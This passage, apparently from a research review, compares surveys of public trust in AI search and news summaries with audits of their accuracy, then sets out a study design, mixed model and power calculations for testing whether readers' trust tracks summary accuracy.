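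The remedy can also be too cautious. Forster and Dickinson found that Clark's own test was very conservative when the materials varied little, so it would miss real differences. Mixed models adapt better because they estimate this variation from the data, but two or three documents provide almost no information about it. Westfall and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary analysis is correct if every participant receives different materials.

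Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, rejects the goal of generalizing to all possible materials. Researchers seldom choose their materials at random, so a formula for random samples may be less reliable than it appears. Simonsohn thinks they should worry less about whether the chosen materials resemble all others and more about whether those materials produce an effect for the reason the researchers propose. Five to ten carefully chosen materials can be enough for that purpose. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, which he wrote with two colleagues, sets out a procedure for choosing them.

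This is persuasive for an experiment that tests a theory, such as whether citations raise trust. It is less persuasive for a hospital that wants to know how a summariser will perform on next year's patients, because their records are not in the study. The hospital needs a sample of records that resemble its own, large enough to include rare failures. The later section on study design covers how many raters and documents a study needs.

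Simonsohn also recommends showing the results for each item as well as the average, which suits both purposes. In one experiment he reanalysed, participants chose partners from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. For Black partners, the pose seemed to make no difference on average (23% and 22%). But about half of the partners showed a clear effect, some in one direction and some in the other, and one man's share fell from 47% to 13% when he took the expansive pose. Equal average trust in AI and human-written summaries could hide a similar pattern. Readers might trust the AI version more for some records and less for others, and researchers would have to compare each summary's trust score with its accuracy to find out whether readers were right.

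## Public trust in AI search and news summaries compared with audits

Opinion surveys cover thousands of people and audits cover thousands of AI outputs, so both have larger samples than the medical studies. But survey respondents report their trust in a product in general, while auditors check particular outputs and don't measure whether anyone trusted them. Comparing the two can show that public trust is far too high or too low, but not whether people trust accurate summaries more than inaccurate ones.

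### What people say in surveys

The *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), from Oxford University's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, describes a survey of about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. In the past week, 54% had seen an AI-generated answer to a search. Those people were asked, "Generally speaking, do you trust or distrust these answers?" Half trusted them, 20% distrusted them, and most of the others chose "neither".

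Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025. Pew recruits its panel from randomly selected home addresses, so its respondents represent the public much better than people who volunteer for a browser trial. Of those who had seen AI summaries in search results, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. A year later, the share with at least some trust had risen to 58%, according to *Tuesday, December 8, 2026* in the newsletter Plainspoke.

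In 2025, Pew and the Reuters Institute found similar levels of trust but very different levels of distrust. Pew found that 46% had little or no trust, compared with the Reuters Institute's 20%. Much of the gap may come from the answer options. Between a quarter and a third of the Reuters Institute's respondents chose the neutral answer, whereas almost nobody falls in the middle in Pew's published answers.

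Measured trust also depends on which respondents are counted. In the Reuters Institute's annual news survey for 2026, 44% of people who actively used chatbots for news trusted AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Among all respondents, 20% did, according to Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. In the institute's separate AI survey, repeated in nine countries in 2026, 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, according to Simon (2026), *AI is becoming an information gateway*. These people had chosen to use AI, and people who distrust it are less likely to do so, whereas search engines show summaries to everyone.

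None of these questions mentions accuracy, but a BBC survey found in 2025 that just over a third of UK adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

| Survey | Whose answers count | What they were judging | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | People who had seen AI search answers in the past week | Those answers in general | 50% |
| Pew, 2025 | US adults who had seen AI search summaries | The information in them | 53% (at least some trust) |
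| Pew, 2026 | US adults who had seen AI search summaries | The information in them | 58% (at least some trust) |
| BBC, 2025 | UK adults | AI's ability to produce accurate summaries | Just over a third |
| Reuters Institute news survey, 2026 | All respondents | AI answers about news | 20% |
| Reuters Institute AI survey, 2026 | People who used AI to answer factual questions | The answers | 75% |

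*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. This figure doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong, because people can't report errors they missed and may have mistaken some true statements for false ones. Only 29% of the same group found it easy to tell what was true, according to Plainspoke.

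### One claim in nine

The most detailed audit of search summaries is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). In March and April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 trending searches on Google from a US location and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into separate claims and compared each claim with the pages the overview cited. It gave each of the 98,020 claims it could check one of five labels.

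| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gives 2023) | 1.4% |
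| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count claims with the last three labels as unsupported. These make up 11.0% of claims, or about one in nine. "Omitted" means that the claim is missing from the sources. They did not check whether the overviews left out important points from the sources.

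Every claim was supported in 42% of the overviews, and the other 58% had at least one unsupported claim. If every overview had contained 13 claims, the average number, and the unsupported ones had been scattered at random, only about 22% of overviews would have had none (0.89¹³), so the unsupported claims were concentrated in certain overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half the claims had support. Readers would benefit from being able to recognise the worst overviews.

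Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. They found no mistakes among the 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted". The model was less reliable at extracting facts, the first step. In a sample of 100 overviews, it missed about one fact in six, so those facts were never checked against the sources.

The 11% is also an average for trending searches, half of which were about sport. Only 74 of the overviews were about health. The rate for everyday searches may differ.

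### Why an unsupported claim can be true

Auditors count a claim as unsupported if they can't find it in the cited pages, but it may still be true. For example, Coachella tickets may well be available on AXS even though none of the pages cited in the overview mentions it. If they are, the overview gives readers correct information without showing where it came from, which is still a real fault.

The audit may have missed support for some claims because its software did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which overviews often cite. Xu and colleagues calculate that the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3% if such pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cited them. The 5.3% figure is too low under their own definitions, because a claim that one cited page contradicts and a video supports is "ambiguous", which still counts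 as unsupported. Reclassifying only the unmentioned claims would lower the rate to about 6.7%.

Other pages had changed by the time the software read them. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, only 48% of claims had support. Google had probably displayed the correct temperature, but the software opened the weather page hours or days later, after the forecast had changed.

A claim can also be false even though the cited page supports it, if the page is wrong. The 2.7% of claims that a cited page contradicted are the strongest evidence of error, since Google chose those pages to back up the overview. Even in those cases, the page may be out of date and the overview correct.

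### The audit of news assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They judged the answers on accuracy, sourcing and context, and on whether they separated opinion from fact.

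The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, in 20%, although its full headline says that assistants misrepresent news content "45% of the time". An answer can have a significant issue without misstating the news, for example if it reports an event correctly but credits the wrong broadcaster. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

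A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the audit lists a broad range of problems, including invented sources, refusing to answer a legitimate question and sounding overconfident. A news organisation can reasonably care about all of these, but not all of them are failures of accuracy.

The assistants' 45% can't be compared directly with the 11% for AI Overviews, because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of claims. 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 45% either, because the journalists counted only significant issues, while Xu and colleagues counted every unsupported claim, however trivial.

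The assistants have changed considerably since 2025, so the audit's figures may not describe current versions. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the partners were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but they don't seem to have published a second round. Advanced Television was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026.

### What the comparison can show

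Comparing Pew's 58% with the 89% of claims that had support doesn't show that Americans trust AI summaries too little, because the 58% is a share of people rather than an estimate of how many claims are right. Even if everyone correctly believed that 89% of claims had support, people would still disagree about whether that was good enough to trust.

Few people trust AI summaries a lot, and most of the claims in the summaries have support, so these figures don't clearly show whether public trust matches accuracy. Only an extreme mismatch would be clear, such as nearly everyone trusting the summaries a lot when an audit had found serious errors in most of them.

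Even a perfect measure of average trust would not show whether people trust the right summaries. Suppose that readers trust the overview in front of them 58% of the time, and that 42% of overviews have support for every claim, as in the audit. If *t* is the share of overviews that readers trust and *a* is the share with full support, the share with both properties lies between these limits:

max(0, *t* + *a* − 1) ≤ share trusted and fully supported ≤ min(*t*, *a*)

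With *t* = 0.58 and *a* = 0.42, the limits are 0 and 0.42. The table shows these limits for 100 overviews, 42 of which have full support.

| How trust relates to support | Fully supported overviews that readers trust | Other overviews that readers trust | Total trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust follows support as closely as possible | 42 of 42 | 16 of 58 | 58 |
| Trust has no relation to support | 24 of 42 | 34 of 58 | 58 |
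| Trust goes to the wrong overviews | 0 of 42 | 58 of 58 | 58 |

All three rows fit the survey and the audit equally well. In the first row, readers are very good at recognising sound overviews, while in the last they misjudge more overviews than they judge correctly. Researchers would have to record trust and accuracy for the same overviews to find out which row is closest to the truth.

About 4,300 people in Pew's 2026 sample had seen AI summaries, which gives the 58% a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points before adjusting for weighting. Surveying more people would shrink that margin, but all three rows would still be possible even if it were zero.

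Pew's samples are large enough that chance alone would rarely produce a rise in average trust from 53% to 58%. The reason for the rise is less clear. The summaries may have improved, or people may have become used to them. The group answering the question also grew, from about 74% of adults to 83%, according to figures in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). Without audits that used the same method in both years, nobody can say whether accuracy rose too.

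The Reuters Institute reports that in the 2025 survey, people's trust in AI search answers was conditional for health and politics, and many checked those answers elsewhere. Yet Xu and colleagues found the highest shares of supported claims in these two subjects (94.8% and 93.7%). People therefore seem to be most cautious where the overviews are most faithful to their sources.

This caution may still be sensible, because a mistake about a medicine can do more harm than one about a football match. A summary can also be dangerous even if every claim in it is supported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical AI Overviews, cites earlier research on baby care and pregnancy in which the vast majority of overviews left out basic medical safeguards. Xu and colleagues' method could not have detected such omissions.

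Of the survey respondents who trusted AI search answers, 46% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to learn more rather than to verify the answer. Alternatively, they may trust the answers because they have clicked and found that the sources agree, in which case trust would partly follow accuracy. In the experiment with random citations, by contrast, participants who looked at citations trusted the answers less. But many of those citations were irrelevant by design, and the survey records only what people remember doing.

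### Buying after reading an AI summary

People who distrust AI in general may still act on what it writes. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the example of an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, in which Abeer Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either original product reviews or chatbot summaries of them. People said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading summaries of positive reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the originals.

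The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Assuming the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11 to 52 percentage points even if each person had given the same answer every time, leaving only 35 independent answers per group. That interval doesn't account for variation between reviews, and the researchers deliberately chose very positive and very negative ones. The effect on ordinary, mixed reviews could be much smaller.

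Live Science contrasts the result with surveys in which most Americans say they don't trust AI. But those surveys questioned other people, and the article gives no trust ratings for the 70 participants. Perhaps the participants readiest to buy also trusted AI most. The experiment on memories of a car accident is better evidence of a divergence, because the same people were also asked about their trust in AI, and distrust did not noticeably protect them. Alessa and colleagues' participants also only said what they would buy, which is closer to reliance than a trust rating but is not a purchase.

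The effect may not be specific to AI, because the participants compared an AI summary with a full review, not with a summary written by a person. Anyone who shortens a favourable review is also likely to leave out a minor complaint, such as one about the battery in the fourth paragraph.

The article's headline cites an "alarming 60% hallucination rate", and the text says that chatbots hallucinated this often when users asked about the reviews. The figure more likely comes from a separate test in which the researchers gave language models descriptions of real news stories and falsified versions, and asked them to judge which were true. Alessa told Live Science that models might deny that an event had occurred if it took place after their training ended. Judging recent news is much harder than summarising a review, because the model is given the review but may have learned nothing about the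 event. The 60% is therefore probably not the share of product summaries that contained false statements.

The chatbots changed the sentiment of the original review in 26.5% of cases, which is a more relevant figure for the summaries. A summary can do this without saying anything false, by leaving out or softening a criticism. The figure doesn't prove that the altered summaries caused the extra willingness to buy. That would require comparing them with the summaries that preserved the reviewer's opinion.

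Convenience may be one reason people use AI without trusting it much. Simon reports that when the Reuters Institute asked people in 2026 why they used AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said the information was more reliable than from other sources. Convenience also seems to influence how people respond to summaries they did not request. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% but did not make users any more satisfied.

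## How to test whether trust tracks accuracy

Each of the studies described so far did part of what is needed to test whether trust tracks accuracy. The following design combines those parts. It uses a hospital's summariser as the example, but would suit news or search summaries equally well.

### Choosing and labelling the summaries

The researchers first draw documents at random from those the system will summarize, such as the records of all patients discharged from a hospital in a given month. If the hospital will release only some records, the researchers can still treat them as a sample in the analysis. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), this requires only that they could have chosen other materials. But the less random the choice, the weaker the case for applying the result to the hospital's other records.

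The system summarises each document. Experts then compare every summary with its source before any reader rates it, so that readers' ratings can't influence the experts. As in the Galway trial's plan, two experts work independently and a third settles disagreements. The researchers report how often the first two agreed, separately for false statements and omissions.

The experts also need a rule for statements that are true but absent from the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent language models, using software to check the facts. On science news, the human-written summaries scored below the models' average when the software accepted only the source as evidence, but not when it also accepted outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people often adding context on purpose. The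 experts should therefore not count a correct explanation of a medical term as a false addition, and they should be free to look things up.

Natural errors are hard to collect from a good system. Irons and colleagues planted errors because all 15 of their model's answers were correct. Suppose a study needs 40 inaccurate summaries, and two experts each spend ten minutes checking every summary. If one summary in ten is inaccurate, they have to check about 400, which takes a combined 133 hours. If one in fifty is inaccurate, they have to check about 2,000, which takes 667 hours. Software could pick out suspicious summaries first, but the study would then contain mainly the kinds of error that software can find.

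Planted errors take less work to obtain than real ones, but they may be easier or harder to notice. Irons and colleagues edited theirs to match the correct answers in format and level of detail. Sim and colleagues took wrong sentences from other AI outputs. An expert can also correct an error that the system made in a summary, which gives two versions that differ only in that error.

The study should include both natural and planted errors and compare how much each kind lowers trust. If planted errors lower it much more, they are too obvious, and results based on them would overstate how well trust tracks accuracy.

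### Asking about trust and recording behaviour

Readers see the summaries in random order, because they may trust every later summary less after catching an obvious error. After each summary, they answer a question such as "What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that an expert who compared this summary with the patient's record would find no important error or omission?"

A separate question about clarity lets readers rate the style. Liu and colleagues' raters scored human-written summaries higher for faithfulness but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher for coherence. A single quality rating would have mixed these two judgments.

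Researchers can use percentage ratings to measure calibration only if they adjust for the share of inaccurate summaries in the study. Suppose half the summaries are inaccurate, and readers give accurate ones an 85% chance of being correct and inaccurate ones 75%. Their average rating is 80%, which makes them look 30 points overconfident. If only 10% of the system's summaries are inaccurate in normal use, the same ratings average 84% (0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 75), and readers are 6 points too cautious. Researchers don't need to make this adjustment when they measure discrimination, because the 10-point gap between ratings of accurate and inaccurate summaries is the same in both cases.

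To measure reliance, the researchers give readers something to do with each summary, such as approving a list of medicines or asking for the full record. Software logs whether readers open the source and for how long. Irons and colleagues excluded participants who had not opened the supporting information. That suited an experiment on how well different aids work, but in this test it would remove the people who trust a summary without checking it.

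In any such study, asking readers about trust may itself prompt them to check the source. The researchers can test this by asking a random half of the readers about trust only once, after the last summary. If the two halves open the source equally often before then, the question probably has little effect on checking. They could also withhold the source from some readers at random to measure how much trust depends on being able to check.

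### A model of trust and accuracy

A mixed model, or *mixed-effects model*, can separate the effect of accuracy from differences between readers and between documents. For this study it would be:

trustᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁ × accurateⱼ + uᵢ + vᵢ × accurateⱼ + wⱼ + eᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trustᵢⱼ | The rating that reader *i* gives to the summary of document *j* |
| accurateⱼ | 1 if the experts labelled that summary accurate, 0 if they labelled it inaccurate |
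| β₀ | Average trust in inaccurate summaries |
| β₁ | The gap, or how much more readers trust accurate summaries on average |
| uᵢ | How generous or strict reader *i* is when rating inaccurate summaries |
| vᵢ | How much reader *i*'s own gap differs from the average gap |
| wⱼ | How much more or less readers trust this summary than others with the same label, for example because the illness is familiar |
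| eᵢⱼ | Everything else, including reader *i*'s particular reaction to this summary |

The last four terms average zero, and the model estimates how much each varies. The main result is β₁, the average gap in trust between accurate and inaccurate summaries. If it is zero, readers do not trust accurate summaries more on average. The spread of vᵢ, which is how much the gap varies between readers, also matters because a small average gap could combine some readers who notice errors with others who never do. If readers see accurate and inaccurate summaries of the same document, the model also needs a term for how much the gap varies between documents.

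Leaving the rater or document term out of a statistical model can produce false findings. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) simulated comparisons of equally good summarisers, with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. When the same three people gave all the ratings, standard tests that ignored differences between raters produced false positives about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 raters, the rate was still about 8%. Without the document term, the rate can approach 100% as the number of participants grows.

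If the study uses a 1-to-7 scale instead of percentages, Steen and Markert's version of the model is more suitable. It treats the scores as ordered categories, so the step from 3 to 4 need not mean as much as the step from 6 to 7.

Before collecting ratings, the researchers publish their plan in a registry. The plan should state the model, how serious an error must be for a summary to count as inaccurate, which participants they will exclude and which questions make up the trust score. Otherwise they could try several versions of the analysis and report the most striking result. Such choices can matter a great deal, as they did when Ahmed and colleagues dropped statements from their trust score.

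### How many summaries and readers

Suppose that every reader rates every summary on a five-point scale, that the document variance is 0.25 and that the residual variance is 0.5. With *n* accurate summaries, *n* inaccurate ones and *R* readers, Judd and colleagues' formula for this kind of design gives

standard error of the gap = √(2 × 0.25 / *n* + 2 × 0.5 / (*n* × *R*))

Differences in generosity cancel out because a generous reader raises the ratings of both groups equally. The formula also assumes that all readers are equally sensitive to accuracy, so every vᵢ is zero.

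*Power* is the chance that a study will detect a real gap. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With ten summaries of each kind and 50 readers, the standard error is √(0.05 + 0.002) ≈ 0.228 points, so the smallest detectable gap is about 0.64 points (2.8 × 0.228).

| Summaries | Readers | Ratings | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
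|---|---|---|---|
| 10 accurate, 10 inaccurate | 50 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 10 accurate, 10 inaccurate | 500 | 10,000 | 0.63 |
| 40 accurate, 40 inaccurate | 50 | 4,000 | 0.32 |
| 40 accurate, 40 inaccurate, in four sets of 20 | 48, with 12 reading each set | 960 | 0.34 |

Using four times as many summaries halves the smallest gap the study can detect, while recruiting ten times as many readers barely reduces it. Few people would read 80 summaries carefully, but each person can read only some of them. In the last row, each person reads 20, and the 960 ratings can detect a much smaller gap than 10,000 ratings from a study where everyone reads the same 20. Judd and colleagues recommend dividing up the material this way when each response takes a lot of effort.

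With ten summaries of each kind, the study could detect a gap of about 1.1 points, which Ahmed and colleagues found among students, but would probably miss a gap of 0.20, which they found among online workers. Detecting the smaller gap with 50 readers would take about 100 summaries of each kind.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. The multiplier of 2.8 is slightly too low for a study with only 20 summaries, and a more exact calculation gives 0.68 instead of 0.64. Readers also probably differ in their sensitivity to accuracy. If their individual gaps had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the detectable gap with 40 summaries of each kind and 50 readers would be 0.38 instead of 0.32. The variances are invented, so researchers would need a pilot study to estimate them for their own documents.

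*Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) reports the same pattern in simulations based on real data from language-production experiments. For one effect, 45 online participants were enough for 80% power with 90 items, but with 20 items, power stayed below 60% even with 96 participants.

Matched pairs are even more efficient. Suppose 20 documents each have an accurate and an inaccurate summary, and each of 50 readers rates one summary per document, half of them accurate. The smallest average gap the study can detect then depends on how much the gap varies between documents. If its standard deviation is 0.3 points, the study can detect an average gap of about 0.23 points with only 1,000 ratings.

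For comparing summarisers on a fixed budget, Steen and Markert recommend collecting one rating for each of many summaries rather than several ratings for each of a few. This is harder when testing whether trust tracks accuracy, because an expert must also check each summary. An expert's time may cost far more than a reader's, so using fewer summaries with several readers each can be a sensible compromise.

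### When the experts are wrong

Experts miss errors and sometimes object to correct statements. If they wrongly label a random 10% of the accurate summaries and 10% of the inaccurate ones, the measured gap in trust will be 80% of the true gap. A true gap of 0.64 points would shrink to about 0.51, and a study designed to detect a gap of 0.64 would often miss one that small.

Mistakes in the labels can also exaggerate the gap. Experts are most likely to miss plausible errors, which readers are likely to miss too. If the experts label those summaries accurate, the inaccurate group will contain mainly obvious errors, and readers will seem better at detecting errors than they are. High agreement between experts doesn't rule this out. To check for it, researchers can plant errors in some of the summaries without telling the experts, then count how many the experts find.

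### What researchers report

Readers can judge these problems in a study only if the researchers describe what they did, and many descriptions are incomplete. Steen and Markert surveyed 58 papers on new summarisation systems, published from 2017 to 2019, that included ratings by people. The papers contained 95 such evaluations, and only 26 fully described how summaries were assigned to raters. Without that detail, "100 summaries with three ratings each" could mean three raters or 300. Only eight evaluations covered faithfulness to the source.

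More recent papers have similar gaps. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long AI-generated texts, including summaries. They looked for 20 details, such as the instructions to raters, the number of raters and how the researchers resolved disagreements. Not every detail applies to every study, so they expected most papers to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported seven, even though they counted any mention, however vague.

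The most common number of raters was three. Among papers with more than one rater, about half reported how well the raters agreed. None of the 284 papers used a power calculation to choose the sample size. When a paper leaves out details, others cannot tell whether the study was badly run.

Mei and colleagues summarize their own study in a sample paragraph to show that researchers can report the essentials briefly. The sample's agreement figures differ from those in the paper's methods section. For yes-or-no questions, for example, the sample gives 73% and the methods section gives 81%. The mismatch may be left over from an earlier draft, but it shows that even careful authors need someone to check such figures.

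### What a small study can claim

Small studies can be useful if researchers claim only what they measured. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 26 creative professionals develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. Each person used a plain version and one that underlined each quote in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely it matched the source. Average trust was 5.11 out of 7 with the underlines and 4.58 without.

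The researchers also report that participants hovered over citations six times as often with the underlines. But 525 of the 555 hovers were on the underlines, which the plain version lacked. Hovers on the ordinary citation numbers fell from about 90 to 30. Participants opened source documents somewhat more often (2.58 times each instead of 1.77), but that difference could have been due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people noticed and explored the underlines than that they checked more sources.

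Xu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether participants detected errors, so they cannot say that checking became more accurate. They reviewed the 84 quotes underlined in yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, mostly because the AI had invented them or attributed them to the wrong source. These errors occurred naturally, and the researchers knew which quotes contained them. If participants had rated their trust in individual quotes, the researchers could have compared trust in the wrong quotes with trust in the correct ones.

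Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, measured both perceived reliability and accuracy, but for different summaries. Thirty social scientists and students used an academic search engine with and without GPT-4o mini summaries of the top five results. The 25 who rated the summaries' reliability gave them an average of 4.77 out of 7. Three of the researchers assessed the summaries for ten other searches and judged five correct, four partly correct and one incorrect.

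Neither figure is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the average reliability rating runs from about 4.1 to 5.4, and the Wilson interval for the share of correct summaries runs from 24% to 76%. Participants also rated the summaries as a group, after the search task, and many had probably read only part of them. The page showed about half of each summary until the participant expanded it. On average, participants expanded a summary about once per session.

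The study does support more modest claims. Half of the participants preferred the version with summaries, and eight preferred the one without. One participant thought the red text looked like an error message, and another did not notice the summary. The accuracy check revealed specific faults, such as leaving out one of the five results. Software could look for these faults before displaying a summary. Schott and colleagues describe most of their numerical comparisons as a source of hypotheses, which is appropriate for a study of this size.

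Tests of those hypotheses should use new searches as well as new participants. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this for experiments in general, and it often recommends a larger set of materials too.
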